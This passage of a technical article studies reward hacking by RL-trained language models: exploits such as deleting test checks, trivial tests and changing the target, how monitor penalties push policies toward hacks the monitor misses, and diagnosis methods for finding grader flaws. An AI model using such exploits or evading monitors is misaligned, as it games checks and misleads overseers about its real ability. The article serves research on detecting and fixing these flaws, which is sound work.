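- **Constraint removal:** delete the check on the numbers, then submit something like 83 − 10 − 10 − 6, which equals 57 but uses 10 twice and leaves out 96.
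- **Problem substitution:** change the problem to an easier one, for instance by setting the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on example solutions that included a few hacks, so that it would hack more consistently. Trivial tests then made up 2.0% of its outputs, constraint removal 1.6% and problem substitution 0.8%. They also set up a monitor that caught every trivial test and no other exploit, to imitate the blind spots of real detectors.

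Without intervention, the policy learned to use trivial tests in most of its outputs. When Ward and colleagues penalised every output that the monitor flagged, trivial tests disappeared, but constraint removal rose to about 26% of outputs. The size of the penalty had little effect on this pattern.

Constraint removal had been common enough to learn. At 1.6%, it would appear about 16 times in a batch of 1,024 outputs, compared with about 20 times for trivial tests. An investigator who studied only the policy trained without a penalty could easily have dismissed constraint removal as too rare to matter.

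Ward and colleagues suggest that trivial tests keep the policy from exploring other exploits. When trivial tests already earn the reward, an output that uses constraint removal scores no better than other outputs, so it gets less reinforcement. The penalty removes this competition.

Their own method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons to the model. Outputs that the monitor flags update only one set, while all other outputs update both. After training, the developers delete the set that the flagged outputs updated. The monitor never changes the reward, so trivial tests kept earning it. They made up as much as 38% of outputs during training, and the exploits outside the monitor's coverage did not become common. After the deletion, hacks of all types made up 1.6% of outputs, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

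Constraint removal spread when trivial tests stopped earning reward and stayed rare under GRAFT, where trivial tests still earned it, as expected if the explanation is correct. The best evidence is the comparison between training with and without the penalty, because both used the same learning rate. GRAFT used a rate about a third as large, which might also have slowed the spread of a second exploit. The conditions without GRAFT had only three runs each, and nobody varied the frequency of trivial tests while holding everything else fixed.

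Other results in the same paper need a different explanation. GRAFT also reduced hacking in a model that learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, where there was no exploration to pre-empt. In some toy tasks, the policy kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

In one of the toy tasks, a much smaller model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point. On questions about colour, each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" adds 0.1, up to a total of 0.3. Without intervention, the policy learned to use both "indeed" and "actually" often, so learning one did not prevent it from learning the other.

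The difference probably comes from how the rewards combine. The Countdown exploits are redundant, because an output that already passes through one exploit gains nothing from a second. In the toy task, a second word adds to the reward from the first. Masking during training should therefore be strongest between redundant exploits and weaker between additive ones, although these experiments did not test this directly.

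In training logs, a masked exploit may appear as a trigger that stays rare without disappearing, or as one that was spreading until another exploit overtook it. Neither pattern is conclusive. A trigger that spreads once the dominant exploit stops earning reward is stronger evidence.

### Small shares of hacks in fine-tuning data

The hacks in the fine-tuning data came from o4-mini, the OpenAI model that wrote the example solutions for *Countdown-Code*. When it couldn't find an answer, it sometimes altered the test. The researchers then filtered the data in a common way, keeping every example that earned the reward, so the hacks stayed in. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples were hacks.

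This small share had a large effect on some models. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers fine-tuned the other six on the examples first. These six still hacked at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, but Qwen2.5-7B ended at over 96%. When the researchers first removed the hacks from the data, the same model hardly hacked at all, and its true success rate reached about 78%, higher than with any other remedy they tried. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero even with the hacks in its data, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

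The researchers tested whether such models had seen too few hacks by fine-tuning three small ones on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Larger shares generally led to earlier hacking. Llama 3.2 3B now reached about 80% with every share. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the others. The smallest share amounts to 100 hacks, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original data, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number. The comparison is loose because the two data sets also differ in size.

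The examples a policy has seen may also influence which exploit it learns. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, overrode the test in practically every hack, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target every time. The models also differ in size, so the training data may not fully explain the difference. But problem substitution, the rarest of the three exploits at the start of the experiment by Ward and colleagues, was the dominant one for Qwen2.5-3B. A grader's main flaw can therefore appear different depending on which policy trains against it.

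### Masking in detection

When Ward and colleagues penalised trivial tests, the monitor's count fell to zero, but the policy still hacked in about a quarter of its outputs. Trivial tests had kept constraint removal rare, and it became common once they were penalised. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the policy was not hacking.

They also worked out which run a developer would choose using only the training reward and the monitor, scoring each run by its reward minus twice its rate of flagged hacks. With GRAFT excluded, the highest-scoring run was a penalised one that hacked in 28% of its outputs.

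The toy task with the four rewarded words had the same problem. Its monitor flagged every word except "indeed", and under a penalty the policy learned to use "indeed" consistently. Even before training, the monitor caught only one hack in five, since 8.0% of outputs contained a hack and 6.4% contained one that it missed.

Policies can also learn to evade a better monitor. A toy task about addition rewards the same four words, but its monitor catches any output that includes "indeed". Before training, the hack rate was 14.7% and the undetected hack rate was 2.8%, so the monitor caught about four hacks in five. Yet across the six toy tasks, penalised policies ended up hacking almost exclusively in ways that their monitors missed. The share of hacks a monitor catches before training is therefore a poor guide to the share it will catch after a policy has trained against it.

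The penalty did not prevent other forms of cheating on a different task either. Ward and colleagues took the policies trained on Countdown with the penalty and tested them on LeetCode programming problems without further training. The policies wrote trivial tests in only 0.4% of outputs but hard-coded the expected answers in 28.8%, compared with 8.8% for the model before reinforcement learning. The hard-coding rate varied widely between the three runs.

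A penalty works much better when the detector catches every hack. In the Countdown task, every hack requires editing the test or the problem statement, so comparing the returned files with the originals reveals it. *Countdown-Code* penalised all hacks, which brought the hacking rate below 20% while the true success rate continued to improve.

Masking in detection shows up as a fall in the rate of flagged outputs while unearned reward stays high. For the Countdown task, a hidden copy of the original test supplies the reference score. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so their results show that a penalty can redirect hacking, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

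### Masking of ability

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model could do honestly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, which is the usual rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate was an order of magnitude higher if they counted as successes.

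The share of tasks a policy can solve without cheating may lie anywhere between its score when cheating runs count as failures and its score when they count as successes. If a policy solves 40% of its tasks honestly, cheats on 50% and fails the rest, that share could be as low as 40% or as high as 90%. A large gap between the two scores is a sign that exploits are masking ability.

A more direct measurement requires tasks on which the exploits cannot work. Ward and colleagues used a version of the Countdown task without the editable files. Two of the three runs without a penalty had collapsed, and the average honest solve rate in that condition was far below the model's rate before reinforcement learning. This suggests that at least some of the model's ability was lost rather than just hidden. With GRAFT, the honest solve rate rose by roughly 16 percentage points.

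In another experiment, Ward and colleagues made hacking impossible on half the training prompts. Every method then reached about the same honest solve rate, presumably because those prompts still rewarded real solutions.

*Countdown-Code* reports that as hacking began, the true success rate levelled off in some models and fell in others, and describes the fall as unlearning. The fall alone is weak evidence of lost ability, because a policy that overrides the test earns no extra reward for also supplying a correct expression. In one published example, the policy left the expression empty. Such outputs count as failures in the true success rate even if the policy can still solve the problems.

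A low hacking rate does not show that a policy can do the task. One remedy in *Countdown-Code*, a strict warning in the prompt against changing the test, suppressed hacking, but the true success rate fell to zero.

### What a negative finding can mean

When an investigator looks for an exploit and finds none, the grader may not have the flaw, or the policy may not be exploiting it. Another flaw or exploit may be masking it, or the policy may be exploiting the flaw in a way the detector misses.

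The detector is usually the easiest to check. The investigator can add known examples of the exploit to the stored outputs and count how many the detector flags. The monitor in the Countdown experiment would have failed this test for constraint removal. For exploits that nobody has thought of, the investigator needs a reference score instead.

Someone who suspects a specific flaw can write an output that should trigger it and see whether the grader gives credit. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence that a flaw is absent. In an example Zhong and colleagues give from KernelBench, an attacker can also earn a high speedup by slowing down the reference program. Attackers who couldn't see the grader's code never found this method in 49 attempts on one task, while attackers who could see the code used it twice, once for a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

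A sample may contain no trigger because it is too small. At the starting rates in the Countdown experiment, a random sample of 100 outputs would have a 20% chance of containing no constraint removal and a 45% chance of containing no problem substitution.

Whether a policy uses a flaw can also depend on the prompt. *Countdown-Code* trained two models with an instruction that described the loophole, and they exploited it nearly every time. When the researchers removed the instruction for testing, hacking almost disappeared. A test without the instruction would correctly show that the policies were not using the flaw, but would not show how readily they could.

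Masking during training is hard to rule out from outputs alone, because a masked exploit can be as rare as one the policy would never adopt. In the Countdown experiment, constraint removal and problem substitution both started below 2%, and only constraint removal rose to 26% when trivial tests no longer earned reward. Nobody has reported what the policy would do if constraint removal stopped earning reward too.

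## Inferring sets of flaws from logged outputs

An investigator who wants to know why a score is too high usually starts from a log of outputs, their rewards, a reference grader's verdicts, and the known triggers in each output. Engineers who repair circuits and programs have a similar problem, because when a device has several faults, they see only its wrong results. They use logical methods to find every set of faults that could explain the results, and statistical methods to rank individual suspected faults. Both kinds of method also work for graders, with some limits.

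### Conflict sets and diagnoses

The logical theory of diagnosis goes back to two papers. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a description of how a system behaves when all its components work. If an observation contradicts that description, at least one component must be faulty. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program based on the same idea that troubleshoots digital circuits.

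Both papers use a small circuit with three multipliers and two adders. The multipliers M1, M2 and M3 each multiply 2 by 3, so each should output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3, so both should output 12. A2 outputs 12, but A1 outputs 10.

A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. One conflict set here is {M1, M2, A1}, because A1 would have output 12 instead of 10 if all three worked. A2's correct output of 12 gives another, {M1, M3, A1, A2}. If M1 and A1 work, M2 must have output 4 for A1 to output 10. If M3 and A2 also worked, A2 would then have output 10 instead of 12.

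A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure, with everything else working, is consistent with all the observations. Reiter also requires it to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would do. He proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set $\Delta$ shares at least one member with every conflict set $S$:

$$\Delta \cap S \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } S.$$

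The circuit's four diagnoses are {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. A fault in M2 alone could account for the 10, but it would also have made the output of A2 wrong, so {M2} is not a diagnosis.

### From circuits to graders

Nobody has a description of a language-model judge as exact as a circuit diagram, but a simpler version of the theory doesn't require one. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona (2016), in *The minimal hitting set generation problem*, describe a system that carries out a series of transactions, each involving some of its components. If a transaction fails, at least one of its components must be faulty, so a diagnosis is a hitting set of the failed transactions.

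For a grader, the transactions are the policy's outputs and the components are the suspected flaws. A flaw is involved in an output if the output contains that flaw's trigger. Each wrongly credited output therefore gives the set of flaws whose triggers it contains, and a candidate diagnosis must include at least one flaw from every set.

Suppose a judge of essays may have three flaws: giving credit for repeated keywords (K), for made-up citations (C) and for length (L). Unlike in the earlier essay example, any of these flaws that is real is enough to earn credit without the others. The log contains three wrongly credited essays. One has repeated keywords and made-up citations, one has made-up citations and is long, and one has repeated keywords and is long. The sets are

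$$\{K, C\},\quad \{C, L\},\quad \{K, L\}.$$

No flaw is in all three, so no single flaw can explain the log. Any two flaws can, which leaves three minimal diagnoses: {K, C}, {K, L} and {C, L}.

Reiter's algorithm finds the diagnoses by growing a tree. It starts with one of the sets, say {K, C}, and makes a branch for each member. On the branch for K, the essay with {C, L} is still unexplained, so the branch splits again and ends in {K, C} and {K, L}. On the branch for C, the unexplained essay is {K, L}, which gives {K, C} again and {C, L}. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that the published algorithm can miss diagnoses, and corrected it. The tree is unnecessary for a short list of flaws, because a computer can check all 1,024 subsets of ten flaws almost instantly.

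The log has already established something useful, namely that the judge has at least two of the three flaws. It can't establish which two.

### Choosing the next test

De Kleer and Williams choose each new measurement by how much it should reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of diagnosis $i$. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

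Suppose experience with similar judges suggests probabilities of 0.5 for {K, C}, 0.3 for {K, L} and 0.2 for {C, L}. The entropy is then 1.49 bits. The investigator can test for a flaw by submitting a poor essay that contains only its trigger. If the test shows that L is real, {K, L} and {C, L} remain, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. If it shows that L is not real, only {K, C} remains and the entropy is zero. Each result has a probability of 0.5, so the expected entropy after the test is 0.49 bits, and the test is worth 1 bit. The same calculation for the other flaws gives these values:

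| Flaw tested | Diagnoses that include it | Probability that it is real | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | {K, L}, {C, L} | 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| C | {K, C}, {C, L} | 0.7 | 0.88 bits |
| K | {K, C}, {K, L} | 0.8 | 0.72 bits |

K, the flaw the investigator most suspects, is the least useful one to test. It is probably real, so confirming it would rule out only {C, L}, which was already the least likely diagnosis.

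De Kleer and Williams choose each measurement after seeing the previous result, rather than fixing all the tests at the start. They look only one measurement ahead, because planning a whole sequence takes too much computation. They also assume that every measurement requires the same resources. That is often false for graders, since submitting an essay requires far less time and compute than retraining a policy. An investigator might instead compare tests by how much information they provide for the resources they use.

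These figures also assume that one submission is enough to show whether the judge has a flaw. A judge with the flaw may accept submissions that trigger it only some of the time. If it accepts poor long essays 40% of the time, a single rejection is weak evidence that the flaw is absent, but ten rejections in a row would have a probability of only 0.6%.

### The preference for small sets

Reiter justifies minimal diagnoses by parsimony, the principle that we should suspect no more components than the observations require. But the minimal diagnoses are only a summary of the possible diagnoses. Rodler (2020), in *DynamicHS*, explains that if a model specifies how components behave when they work but not when they fail, every larger set that contains a minimal diagnosis also explains the observations. So in the essay example, all three flaws could be real.

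The tests above gave this possibility no weight. Each pair implies that the third flaw is not real. If the investigator tests all three flaws and finds that all are real, every minimal diagnosis is wrong and {K, C, L} replaces them. Reiter gives a similar case for the circuit. All four diagnoses imply that M2 outputs either 4 or 6, so if someone measures its output as 5, all four are wrong and four new diagnoses, each with three components, replace them.

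How much this matters depends on how common flaws are. Suppose each of the three flaws independently has a probability $r$ of being real. Before anyone looks at the log, a given pair without the third flaw has probability $r^2(1-r)$, and all three together have probability $r^3$. Once the log has ruled out everything else, the probability that all three are real is

$$\frac{r^3}{3r^2(1-r) + r^3} = \frac{r}{3 - 2r}.$$

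This is 0.3% if $r$ is 1%, 25% if $r$ is 50%, and 57% if $r$ is 80%. Most components of a circuit work, so preferring small sets makes sense there. But a grader flaw is usually suspected because an audit or an earlier incident pointed to it. It may well be more likely real than not, and then the largest set can be the best guess.

### When the sets suggest the wrong repair

A minimal diagnosis can explain a log without showing how to fix the grader. In the earlier essay judge, K and C were redundant, while length (flaw L) earned credit only in essays that also praised their own thoroughness (flaw P). Suppose every wrongly credited essay contains the triggers for both K and C in one log, and for both L and P in a second. The minimal diagnoses are {K} and {C} for the first log and {L} and {P} for the second. Each diagnosis contains only one flaw, although each log involves two.

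But closing L alone would remove the credit, while closing K alone would not. The two logs have the same form, so the sets don't show which repair will work. The interaction terms would, but calculating them requires scores from the judge with some of its flaws closed.

Testing flaws individually also misleads the investigator when the flaws are jointly necessary. A poor essay that is long but contains no self-praise earns nothing extra, so L appears not to be real. Testing P alone gives the same result. The investigator then rejects both flaws and concludes that no combination of them explains the log, even though both are real.

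The circuit avoids this problem because its description specifies how the components affect one another. For a grader, the investigator can add "L and P together" to the list as a separate candidate. A list of ten flaws has 45 pairs, which is manageable, but it also has 120 combinations of three. Engineers have had to make similar additions for some machines. Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu, in *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, extend the theory to equipment such as printers, where several components handle the same object and can interact in complex ways.

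### Faults that compensate for each other

Two faults can cancel out and produce a correct result. De Kleer and Williams work through a case in which M2 outputs 4 instead of 6 and A2 adds 2 too many, so A2 still outputs 12. Their program starts from a 1% chance that any given component is faulty. Given outputs of 10 from A1 and 12 from A2, it calculates a 48% probability of a fault for each of A1 and M1. The best next measurement is M1's output, which would distinguish them. That output is 6, the correct value, so the probability that A1 alone is faulty rises to 94%, even though A1 is working correctly.

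The error becomes apparent only when someone measures M2's output and finds 4. After one more measurement, the true pair has a probability of 97%. De Kleer and Williams mention 90% as a possible threshold for ending a search, which would have ended this one at the wrong component, though they advise a higher threshold where a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences.

Roos (1993), in *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis*, observes that a correct output means either that none of the relevant components is faulty or that at least two faults cancel out. He considers cancellation very unlikely if a component can output many different values, but not in digital circuits, where a component can output only two. A pass/fail grader is like a digital circuit in this respect.

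An error that takes away deserved credit can cancel out a grader flaw that gives undeserved credit. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 for made-up citations and wrongly deducts 0.2 for length. A long essay with made-up citations gets the score it deserves, so it never enters the list of wrongly credited outputs. If the policy writes only long essays, the investigator has no evidence of the citation flaw. If the developers later remove the deduction, the same essays will score 0.2 higher. Such deductions are plausible, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges tended to grade more harshly than people.

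### Outputs with no known trigger

If the log also contains a wrongly credited essay with none of the known triggers, that essay's set of flaws is empty, so no candidate diagnosis can include a member of it. No combination of the listed flaws can then explain the log, so the list is incomplete. This is the strongest conclusion available from a log alone, because it doesn't depend on the probabilities or on how the listed flaws interact.

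This inference requires that the reference verdict is correct and that the trigger detectors missed nothing, both of which are easy to check by hand for a few outputs. A language-model judge can also accept an essay by chance, which the investigator can check by having it grade the essay several more times. If the judge keeps accepting the essay, comparing it with similar essays that the judge rejected may reveal the missing flaw.

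Reiter's theory is similarly limited because it needs a fixed list of the components that might fail. He acknowledges that it therefore cannot diagnose bridge faults, which are accidental connections between parts of a circuit that should be separate, since such a connection is not a listed component.

The list of known flaws may be incomplete even if every wrongly credited output contains a known trigger. A long essay, for example, may have received its credit because of an unlisted flaw rather than its length. If 90% of the policy's essays are long, only about one in ten of the essays that benefit from an unlisted flaw will lack the length trigger. Defining triggers narrowly makes this check more sensitive. A trigger of "over 2,000 words" will hide fewer unlisted flaws than "over 500 words", provided the judge gives undue credit for length only to essays over 2,000 words.

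### Ranking triggers with the Ochiai formula

So far the method has used only the wrongly credited outputs. The poor outputs that the grader rejected are evidence too, because a trigger that appears in many of them probably earns little credit.

Software engineers combine both kinds of evidence in spectrum-based fault localization. They run a program's tests, record which statements each test executes, and give a high suspiciousness score to statements that run mostly in failing tests. De Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016), in *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, review dozens of scoring formulas. A widely used one, Ochiai, comes from molecular biology:

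$$s = \frac{a}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)}}.$$

For a grader, triggers take the place of statements, and wrongly accepted outputs take the place of failing tests. $a$ is the number of wrongly accepted outputs that contain the trigger, $b$ is the number that do not, and $c$ is the number of correctly rejected outputs that contain it. The score is 1 if the trigger appears in every wrongly accepted output and in no rejected one. The counts can leave out outputs that deserved to pass, because the grader should accept those whether or not they contain a trigger.

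The following invented log contains six poor essays. K and C are real flaws and L is not, but the essays that contain the triggers for K and C all happen to be long.

| Essay | Repeated keywords (K) | Made-up citations (C) | Long (L) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Accepted |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Accepted |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
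| 5 | No | No | Yes | Rejected |
| 6 | No | No | No | Rejected |
| **Ochiai score** | **0.71** | **0.71** | **0.89** | |

K appears in two of the four accepted essays and in no rejected one, so its score is $2/\sqrt{4 \times 2} = 0.71$, as is C's. L appears in all four accepted essays and one rejected one, so it scores $4/\sqrt{4 \times 5} = 0.89$. The harmless trigger, L, scores highest because each real flaw explains only half of the acceptances, while length occurs with both. Hitting sets also favour L, because the minimal diagnoses are {L} and {K, C}, and preferring the smaller set selects {L}.

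*Fault density, fault types, and spectra-based fault localization* (DiGiuseppe and Jones, 2014) illustrates the same difficulty with a five-line program that has a fault in each branch of an if-statement. Neither fault stands out when the data include failures from both. Removing the failing test that one fault caused moves the other fault to the top of the ranking.

This suggests grouping failures that probably have the same cause and ranking the suspects within each group. If the investigator drops essays 3 and 4, K scores 1.00 and L scores 0.82, so the ranking is right. Forming the groups is difficult without already knowing the causes. De Souza and colleagues cite work by Högerle and others, who found that perfectly separate groups are infeasible in practice. A team including Liblit, Naik and Aiken reported that many standard algorithms failed to pick out useful predictors in programs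 with several bugs, partly because the predictors interacted in complex ways. To separate the bugs, they instead repeatedly match each failing run with the condition in the program that best predicts it.

### Assigning probabilities to whole sets

*Localizing Software Faults Simultaneously* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund) combines the logical and statistical approaches. Its method, Zoltar-M, finds sets of statements that could together explain the failures and ranks these sets by probability, instead of scoring each statement separately.

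A Bayesian calculation of this kind can be adapted to graders. Let $d$ be a candidate diagnosis, $T_i$ the set of flaws whose triggers output $i$ contains, and $f_j$ the false-positive rate of flaw $j$. If each flaw gets its own independent chance to earn acceptance, the probability that the grader accepts a poor output $i$ is

$$P(\text{accept } i \mid d) = 1 - \prod_{j \in d \cap T_i} (1 - f_j).$$

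For each candidate $d$, the investigator multiplies the probabilities of all the verdicts in the log by the prior probability of $d$. Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all candidates gives the probability of that candidate. If the false-positive rates are unknown, the investigator can choose the rates that make the log most probable under each candidate.

In the example, {L} must account for four acceptances and one rejection of long essays. The best-fitting rate is $4/5$, and the probability of the log is $0.8^4 \times 0.2 = 0.082$. With {K, C}, the best-fitting rates are both 1, and so is the probability of the log, because every essay with either trigger passed and every other essay failed. If each flaw has a prior probability of 10%, the two candidates compare as

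$$\underbrace{0.1 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.082}_{\{L\}} = 0.0066 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{0.1^2 \times 0.9 \times 1}_{\{K,\,C\}} = 0.0090.$$

If we consider only these two, the true pair has a probability of 58%. With a prior of 1% per flaw, {L} would lead with 89%, so the result depends on how common we assume flaws are. More rejected essays would make the prior matter less. If the log contained three rejected long essays instead of one, {K, C} would lead narrowly even with the 1% prior, whereas Ochiai would still rank L first, by 0.76 to 0.71.

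Fitting the rates to the log favours larger sets because they have more rates to adjust. An investigator who has measured the false-positive rates separately can avoid this by using the measured values. The formula also assumes that each flaw can earn acceptance without the others, so it will give misleading results when flaws only work together, unless their combination is on the list. Abreu and colleagues say that heuristics need further work for programs with many faults, but an investigator with a list of ten flaws can evaluate every set.

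### How often software faults interfere

Researchers can test these methods on programs with several known faults. De Souza and colleagues report that Debroy and Wong found interference between faults in 67% of the programs they examined. Some faults hid the incorrect behaviour caused by others, while some made it easier to see.

DiGiuseppe and Jones studied a different effect, in which one fault makes another harder to locate. They ran more than 1.6 billion test cases on over 72,000 versions of six programs, each version containing several faults. According to de Souza and colleagues, this interference occurred in 80% of the programs assessed. Even with many faults present, though, the methods were only about 2% less effective at finding a first fault, whichever ranked highest. As the number of faults grew, the remaining ones generally became harder to find, and some became impossible to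 locate, although others became easier. The type of fault made no detectable difference.

*An insight of double-faults interactions in program* reports that two faults in the Siemens programs, a standard set of small test programs, had a less than 1% probability of interfering. This seems to contradict the results above, but it may be a rate per pair of faults, while those results are rates per program. A program with 20 faults has 190 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of interfering, the program would have an 85% chance of containing at least one pair that did.

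The findings of DiGiuseppe and Jones support using a ranking of suspected grader flaws to choose where to start, but not to conclude which flaws are responsible or how important each one is. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) reports that the most widely used method proposed for programs with several faults is to fix the top-ranked fault, rerun the tests and make a new ranking. The paper calls this unrealistic because in practice developers decide which bugs to fix on grounds other than the ranking. With graders, there is also a risk that the top-ranked flaw is redundant, in which case fixing it won't change the verdicts.

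The results may also be too optimistic for graders. Software tests usually exist before anyone looks for a particular fault, and a large suite exercises many different combinations of statements. A trained policy's outputs are much less varied, because the grader's flaws helped shape them.

### Triggers that always occur together

Suppose every poor essay in a log is either long and repeats keywords, or is short and doesn't, and the judge accepts all of the first kind and none of the second. Four different judges would have produced this log. One gives credit for keywords, one for length, one for either, and one only for both together. A method that reads only the log gets the same data in all four cases, so it can't determine which judge produced it.

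None of the methods can distinguish {K} from {L}. Both are minimal diagnoses, and there are no others. Ochiai gives both triggers a score of 1. In the Bayesian calculation, {K} and {L} fit the log equally well, so their relative probabilities stay as the investigator set them in the prior. More essays from the same policy would not change these results if neither trigger ever appeared without the other.

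Training tends to create such correlations. GRPO reinforces whole outputs, so a harmless habit that often accompanies a reward-raising trigger will spread along with it. Once nearly every output contains both, few outputs remain for comparison. Logs from late in training, when exploits are most common, can therefore be the least useful for identifying which trigger raises the reward.

Even when the triggers sometimes occur apart, only the outputs that contain one without the other help identify which flaw is responsible. Suppose a log of 10,000 poor essays contains 50 that repeat keywords without being long and 50 that are long without repeating keywords. If the judge accepted 30 of the short essays and 2 of the long ones, keywords look responsible. But short essays full of keywords may be unusual in other ways. They might also open with a confident summary, and the judge might be rewarding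 that instead.

Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only if the investigator has recorded them. De Souza and colleagues describe a method by Baah and others that uses causal inference to remove some of this confounding in software. It relies on a graph, derived from the program's code, of how the program's statements depend on one another. An investigator studying a policy has no equivalent source for working out why its essays that repeat keywords also tend to be long.

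Logs from early checkpoints can sometimes help, because the triggers may have appeared separately before training brought them together. Outputs from another policy trained against the same grader may also contain different combinations of triggers. If neither source shows the triggers separately, the investigator will have to write or edit an output so that it contains only one of them, or fix one flaw and regrade the outputs.

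## Patch experiments: re-scoring, editing outputs and retraining

When two triggers always occur together in a log, only an experiment can show which one earns the reward. An investigator can close a flaw and grade the stored outputs again, edit an output and submit it to the unchanged grader, or close a flaw and retrain the policy. These experiments can produce different results for the same flaw because each holds something different fixed.

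### Re-scoring stored outputs

Re-scoring changes only the grader and keeps the policy and its outputs fixed. It measures how much of the current outputs' score is due to a flaw, and it requires no training.

Zhong and colleagues used re-scoring to measure the effect of a series of automated repairs to a grader. For one KernelBench task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 133 attacks based on published exploits, 49 attacks of its own and 49 honest solutions. The team scored these same programs against successive versions of the grader. Because the programs stayed fixed, any change in the acceptance rates came from the repairs, but the rates can't show what an attacker would try next.

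The most common mistake is to close flaws only one at a time, which misses redundant flaws such as K and C in the essay judge. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the patch. A language-model judge may score the same essay differently when run again, and a program's running time varies. Regrading everything with no flaws closed measures the size of these changes.

Sometimes the grader receives something other than the stored output. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, describes this error in his own work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks taken from real GitHub issues. A script was supposed to apply each stored code change to the project and run the tests. When only part of a change could be applied, the script dropped the rest, ran the tests and reported no error. None of the 25 confirmed exploits applied under the strict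 default settings. Rajan replaced this step with one that stops unless the whole change applies.

If an agent runs the tests while it works, fixing a flaw before it starts might make an early test fail, and the agent might then keep working. Re-scoring its final files shows how much of their credit depends on the flaw, but not what the agent would have submitted without it.

### Editing the outputs

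Re-scoring requires a grader flaw that someone can repair without changing anything else. KernelBench's timer is a few lines of code, but a reward model's preference for confident wording may depend on billions of weights, and a new prompt for a judge can change many verdicts at once. An investigator can instead edit the outputs. Adding a trigger to an output that lacks it tests whether the grader gives credit for it, and removing a trigger tests whether it raised that particular output's score.

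*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both tests for reward models. A language model proposes features that might explain why two responses to the same prompt received different scores. Another language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, with instructions to change as little as possible and leave existing mistakes alone. The reward model then scores the edited responses. A feature passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

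He and colleagues trained explainers on the results of these tests. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without such training. Even after training, most proposed explanations failed at least one test, so a plausible account of why a grader scored an answer highly needs testing.

Passing is fairly weak evidence, because the test counts only the direction of each change. A rise of 0.01 passes as easily as a rise of 3, and an edit with no real effect would move the score in the expected direction about half the time. The sizes of the changes are more informative, as these published examples show:

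| Prompt | Feature | Change when added | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are used for entertainment? | Mentions the source first | +1.20 | −1.40 |
| Why can cattle fly? | Answers before giving context | +2.73 | −1.31 |
| Why are waves always on land? | Asks which kind of wave is meant | +2.47 | −0.31 |

In the cattle example, the lower-scoring response was muddled. It referred to cattle's "wings or the ability to fly" and then denied that they could fly naturally. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start put the answer first, but it also made the response clearer and more correct. The removal was a cleaner test of answer position, because it moved the answer to the end of the other response without deleting it. Answering first therefore probably raises the score by closer to 1.3 than 2.7, although the comparison is rough because the two responses differ in other ways.

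The waves example has a similar problem. The added question replaced an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, so the response improved in two ways at once. Deleting the other response's invitation to specify a type of wave lowered its score by only 0.31.

A reward model should give more credit to a correct answer. To avoid mistaking this for a flaw, an investigator can score the response with the reference grader before and after the edit. If the reference score also rises, at least some of the extra credit is deserved.

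Rating the edits is a weaker safeguard. He and colleagues asked two language models to rate, from 1 to 10, whether edits to 50 pairs of responses changed the intended feature and preserved everything else. The average ratings were between 9.2 and 9.6, but the cattle and waves examples come from this evaluation. One of the raters, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits.

An edit can also trigger other flaws. Adding a made-up citation makes an essay longer, so a judge that favours length might raise the score whether or not it rewards citations. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to another copy provides a comparison. Using a language model to make the edit can also change the style of the whole text. A method by Reber and others, cited by He and colleagues, corrects for this by rewriting each response twice, so that both versions in the comparison have been through the rewriter.

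Redundancy affects edits as well. If an essay contains both repeated keywords and made-up citations, removing only the keywords may not change its score. The investigator needs four versions of the essay: one with both triggers, two with one trigger each, and one with neither. Some of these may be essays the policy would never write. Their scores are still good evidence about the grader's flaws, but weak evidence about which flaws the policy exploits.

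### Retraining with flaws closed

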